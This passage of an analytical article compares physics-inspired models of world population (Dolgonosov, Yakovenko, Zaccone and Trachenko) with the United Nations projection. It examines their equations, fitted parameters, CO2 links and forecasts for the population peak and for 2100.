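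Court and McIsaac (2020), in *A Representation of the World Population Dynamics for Integrated Assessments Models*, made a broader estimate by using a World Health Organization study of five risks (undernutrition, malaria, dengue, diarrhoea and heat waves) to raise the death rates in a population model with 14 age groups. They found about 1 million additional deaths between 2095 and 2100 with 2 °C of warming, and 6 million with 4 °C. With 8.9 billion people and 2 °C of warming, Dolgonosov's equations remove about 58 million people a year, or 290 million in five years. Court and McIsaac warn that the underlying study is very uncertain and that their results mainly test how the function responds. Their estimate also leaves out war, migration and economic breakdown, but it is hard to explain a factor of almost 300 by these omissions.

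Dolgonosov could reply that the loss term covers more than deaths, since heat also reduces people's ability to work and warming might lead them to have fewer children. But the fall in births has other causes. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who examined fertility in 236 countries since 1950, estimate that humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility this year. They find that a worldwide component of fertility peaked in 1978 and that country-specific trends now drive the decline, which has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

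*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a forecast that world population will peak in 2056, three decades before the United Nations' date. In the best-fitting version of the knowledge-based model, population peaks in 2058, when losses of about 0.9 per cent a year cancel growth. Warming causes roughly three-quarters of those losses. If population does peak in the 2050s because families are small, the model's date will be right but its explanation will be wrong.

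The two explanations lead to different futures after the peak. In the model's surviving runs, the population rises again once the planet cools, because it returns to the upper steady state of more than 10 billion. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no economic force that would return fertility to 2.1 children per woman. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children born to each generation of women has fallen to a low level, it has not rebounded, and they consider persistent low fertility a likely future. Without a recovery in births, the population would not return to 10 billion even on the safe side of the critical curve.

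### Published criticism and Dolgonosov's reply

Court and McIsaac also criticised the knowledge variables in Dolgonosov's 2016 model and in the one by Okuducu and Aral. They wrote that the measure of knowledge and its parameters "hardly find a correspondence with real world data", which in their view casts doubt on the calibration and the forecasts. They added that such models have no age structure and depend on an assumed carrying capacity.

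The 2020 model's fit to the Library of Congress book stock answers part of this objection, but it barely tests the two rules that determine survival: knowledge lasts longer in proportion to population, and the fossil share falls with the square of knowledge.

In *Modeling the Knowledge Production Function Based on Bibliometric Information*, Dolgonosov answered the criticism by pointing to his fits to patents, articles and books, and to a 2024 version of the world model that he had calibrated on extensive data. He repeated that the world system is on the edge of losing stability. But he also found that the assumption of constant knowledge output per person, which the 2024 version also makes, stopped being adequate around the 1980s. Most of the recorded warming happened after that, and every projection covers later years. He wrote that the world model should be rerun with output per person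 that grows with knowledge, but his 2026 paper does not contain that run.

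## Other models fitted to the same records, and their different futures

Physicists have published two simpler models that, like Dolgonosov's equations, reproduce the last few centuries of population growth. The United Nations uses a very different method that tracks births and deaths country by country. All four give about 8 billion people today, but their figures for 2100 range from under 3 billion to about 19 billion.

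### Yakovenko's fit to 12,000 years of population

Yakovenko divides the record since 10,000 BCE into four stages: exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, somewhat faster growth until 1700, nearly hyperbolic growth until 2000, and a slowdown since. One equation describes the first three stages:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The term N/T produces exponential growth, and N²/C produces the hyperbolic growth in von Foerster's 1960 formula. The terms are equal when N = C/T, so a population well below that size grows exponentially and one well above it grows hyperbolically. Yakovenko needs two sets of constants.

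| Period | T | C/T | Year of infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 2,800 years | 0.39 billion | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | 593 years | 0.443 billion | 2030 |

With the older constants, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. The two curves cross in 1693, and from then on the hyperbolic term is four times as strong for the same number of people. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The date fits this explanation only loosely, because steam power did not spread widely until more than a century later.

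He supports it with a straight-line relation between population and CO2. From 1700 to 2000, each additional billion people came with another 17.7 parts per million (ppm):

CO2 = 264 + 17.7N

Here N is in billions. The relation ties the yearly rise in CO2 to the number of people added that year, regardless of how many are already burning fuel, so it failed when population growth slowed. The world now adds roughly 70 million people a year, which would mean a rise of about 1.2 ppm, less than half the actual rise. For today's population the relation gives about 409 ppm, against a measured 425.6 ppm in 2025.

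### Two coupled equations without any harm from CO2

Yakovenko derives his growth equation from a pair of equations:

dN/dt = (F/C_F) N
dF/dt = (N/C) F

F stands for everything that helps people multiply, such as knowledge, technology and infrastructure, and C_F is a constant. A larger F makes the population grow faster, and a larger population makes F grow faster. F/C_F and N/C rise at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. If that difference is 1/T, the growth rate per head is 1/T + N/C, as in the single equation.

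For the period after 1700, Yakovenko takes F to be the extra CO2 in the air, as a measure of fossil fuel use. The equations then predict a straight-line relation between CO2 and population, and he thinks the data confirm this. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that rise hyperbolically towards the same date have a straight-line relation. Savitch and colleagues also used CO2 as a measure of technology, but they added a loss from warming. Yakovenko's equations have no such loss, so more CO2 always speeds up population growth, and the equations lead to an infinite population in 2030.

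### Where the peak of 2030 comes from

To avoid infinity, Yakovenko works with 1/N. Under hyperbolic growth, 1/N falls in a nearly straight line and reaches zero in 2030. He replaces that line with a curve that bends away before reaching zero, a method physicists use for energy levels that approach each other without crossing:

1/N = √(1/N_h² + 1/N_max²)

N_h is the hyperbolic curve and N_max is a fourth adjustable number. Fitting the data after 2000, which lie above the straight line, gives N_max = 8.23 billion. The formula is almost symmetrical around 2030, so it gives about 5.8 billion people in both 1998 and 2062. The modelled population then falls to about 3.6 billion by 2100.

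The calculation does not represent heat, hunger, resources or smaller families. Its formula puts a peak at the date when the old line would have reached zero, whatever caused the slowdown. The physicist Sergey Kapitza smoothed the yearly increase in population instead, which makes population level off. Yakovenko rejects this because the increase would then be largest in 2030, whereas it had already begun to shrink by about 2000. That is a good reason to reject Kapitza's curve, but it does not favour Yakovenko's curve over the many others that stay finite.

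He does offer a reason for the slowdown. Under the hyperbolic law, the time the population needs to grow 2.7-fold at its current rate equals the number of years left until the date when the law makes the population infinite. He argues that this time cannot shrink below a human lifetime, and in his fitted curve it never falls below about 64 years. But a limit on the speed of growth would only stop growth from accelerating, so it does not explain why the population should shrink.

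In a further version, Yakovenko treats population and CO2 as the length and the angle φ of a single arrow:

dN/dt = N² cos φ / C
dφ/dt = N sin φ / C

The angle φ increases with CO2. When it passes a right angle, at about 442 ppm, cos φ turns negative and growth becomes decline. Yakovenko obtained this relation by shifting the date of infinity into the complex numbers, with no reference to climate, although it resembles a mechanism by which CO2 ends growth. This version also requires the population and CO2 curves to have the same width in time. The fitted widths are 32 and 40 years, which he accepts as an approximate match.

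The CO2 forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Yakovenko applies Kapitza's levelling-off formula to CO2 and sets its turning point to 2030, the date from the population fit. In this forecast, the yearly rise peaks at 2.9 ppm in 2030 and halves by 2070, while the concentration approaches about 624 ppm. He calls it optimistic to assume that CO2 will eventually level off.

### Checking the two forecasts

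The population forecast has probably failed already. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which put the population at 8.062 billion in 2023. The United Nations expects about 1.8 billion more people by 2054, an average of 59 million a year. Even at that rate, which is below the current increase, the World Bank total would pass 8.23 billion during 2026. Yakovenko's curve has only 8.17 billion that year, growing by less than 30 million a year. He allowed for a delay of a decade or two, which he considered tiny on the scale of human history, but it would be a large error for a forecast made only five years ahead.

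The CO2 forecast has been more accurate so far. His curve rises by 16.7 ppm between 2019 and 2025, and the measured rise was 15.6 ppm, or 2.6 ppm a year. The yearly rise varies too much for a single year to show a peak. The World Meteorological Organization reported a record rise of 3.5 ppm for 2024, while CSIRO's estimate for 2026 implies a rise of only about 2 ppm. If the yearly rise does peak around 2030, cheaper solar and wind power would be a more likely cause than a population peak, since the population will still be growing.

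### One equation from the physics of glass

Zaccone and Trachenko use an equation they had developed for glasses, in which each small rearrangement of atoms makes the next one easier or harder:

dy/dt = (y/τ) e^(Ky)

Here y is the population divided by its size at the start of the period, and τ is a time scale. As the population rises, growth speeds up if K is positive and slows down if K is negative. No single value of K fits the whole record, so the constants are set separately for each period.

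| Period | K | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1948 | 0.062 | 0.594 | About 18 per cent |
| 1929–1978 | 0.072 | 0.254 | About 20 per cent |
| 1970–2023 | −0.032 | 0.854 | About 9 per cent |

R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of population that the equation reproduces, so a perfect fit scores 1. A value of 0.254 is very poor for five decades of smooth growth, which an ordinary exponential curve would fit much more closely. The 1960 formula was off by only about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The equation can imitate many kinds of growth, but Zaccone and Trachenko's claim that it describes all of them reliably is too strong.

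The equation also yields three different futures. If K became positive again, population would head for infinity, perhaps as early as 2053. With the present K of −0.032 and no limit on population, the equation gives about 19 billion people in 2100 and 73.9 billion in 2260, which Zaccone and Trachenko call clearly unsustainable. The third future, in which population halves by 2064, depends on their suddenly imposing a carrying capacity, κ, of 2 billion.

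The year 2064 seems to be an error. The paper describes a fall of 4 billion people in 29 years, which from today would end in the mid-2050s. Solving its equation from 8.06 billion people in 2023 also gives a halving after about 30 years. The choice of κ matters far more than this apparent error.

| Carrying capacity imposed in 2023 | Time until population halves | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
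| 2 billion | About 30 years | 2.7 billion |
| 3 billion | About 70 years | 3.9 billion |
| 4 billion | More than 300 years | 4.9 billion |
| 12 billion | Never | 10.1 billion |

The population data give no basis for choosing between these rows. Zaccone and Trachenko state that Earth's capacity has not influenced growth since the Industrial Revolution. If so, the record contains no information about κ. They took the figure of 2 billion from published estimates. They mention war, an epidemic or abrupt climate change as possible triggers, but their equation includes none of these.

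### How the United Nations projects population

In its 2024 revision, which it still lists as current, the UN Population Division projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The estimated chance of a peak within this century is 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

The demographers project the population of each of 237 countries and areas, rather than fitting a curve to the world total. They first project fertility, mortality and migration separately. Then they take the number of people of each age and sex and move everyone forward one year at a time, adding births, subtracting deaths and adjusting for migration, which must sum to zero across the world. The United Nations describes the methods in a report that accompanies the projection.

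Fertility typically falls fast at first and more slowly as it nears two children per woman. The demographers fit this pattern to each country's own history and borrow from other countries' experience where that history is short. They treat a country's decline as complete once its five-year average has dropped below two births per woman and then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries and areas had met this test. Once a country meets it, its projected rate fluctuates around a long-run level, which averages 1.62 children per woman across these countries in 2100. For each country still in decline, the demographers simulate 2,000 possible paths and use their average as the main projection.

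The method for deaths is similar. Life expectancy climbs quickly while a country is bringing infectious disease under control, and more slowly once most deaths occur in old age. In the main projection, it rises from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. The demographers treat disasters as temporary. They left the Covid-19 years out of the fit and returned every country to its earlier path in 2024.

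The fertility and mortality projections do not use temperature, CO2 or food supply as inputs. Warming can affect the results only through its effect on past trends. The projection therefore leaves out futures in which heat or failed harvests shorten lives, and its 80 per cent probability covers only the kinds of variation seen since 1950.

Much of the near-term growth is nevertheless secure, because the future parents are already alive. Today's young age structure accounts for 79 per cent of the increase expected by 2054. The date of the peak depends more on what happens to fertility after it has fallen. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and areas, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. Their model projects a population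 peak of 9.0 billion in 2056. The United Nations treats a country's fertility decline as complete after two brief rises. It includes China, Italy and Japan in this group, although none of them is close to replacement level. If those rises do not lead to a lasting recovery, the UN's projected peak is too late and too high.

### The forecasts side by side

Yakovenko's figure for 2100 and both figures for Zaccone and Trachenko follow from their equations. The other entries are published results or come from the runs described earlier.

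| Forecast | Population peak | Population in 2100 | Cause of the decline | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | None; infinite in 2026 | None | None | 3 |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023 | A few years after 2030 | Not meaningful after the turning point | Resource depletion | 35 |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | 8.23 billion in 2030 | 3.6 billion | None modelled | 4, and 3 more for CO2 |
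| Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025, without a limit | None | 19 billion | None | 2 |
| Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025, with a limit | About 8 billion, today | 2.7 billion | A capacity of 2 billion, imposed | 2, and 1 chosen |
| Dolgonosov, 2020, best fit | 9.3 billion in 2058 | 8.9 billion | Mostly warming | 10, and 2 control parameters |
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | Fewer births | About 1,400 for life expectancy alone |

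A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to its reliability. The 1960 model, with three parameters, matched population for about three decades after publication, while Nebel's, with 35, missed the course of industrial output within two years. The UN projection has by far the most parameters, but separate records of births and deaths in each country constrain them. Yakovenko's model and Zaccone and Trachenko's model are fitted only to total population, which changes slowly and provides little information.

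Yakovenko's curve follows the population closely from 1700 to 2023, but its growth rate does not match the real one. The curve's growth rate rises until about 1998, when it peaks at about 1.6 per cent a year, whereas the real rate had been falling since 1962, from about 2 per cent. Checking the curve against yearly growth would have shown the problem before the forecast was made.

For the same reason, the world total will be slow to show whether the United Nations' projection or Dolgonosov's is more accurate. For the mid-2050s, the UN projects about 10 billion people and his best-fitting version gives 9.3 billion. The gap is roughly 7 per cent, while population estimates are themselves uncertain by 4 to 5 per cent. Data on births and deaths could distinguish the projections sooner. In Dolgonosov's equations, warming removes about 0.7 per cent of the population a year by 2058, nearly as much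 as all causes of death do now. If those losses are deaths, life expectancy should already be under heavy pressure, but it has risen by 8.4 years since 1995.
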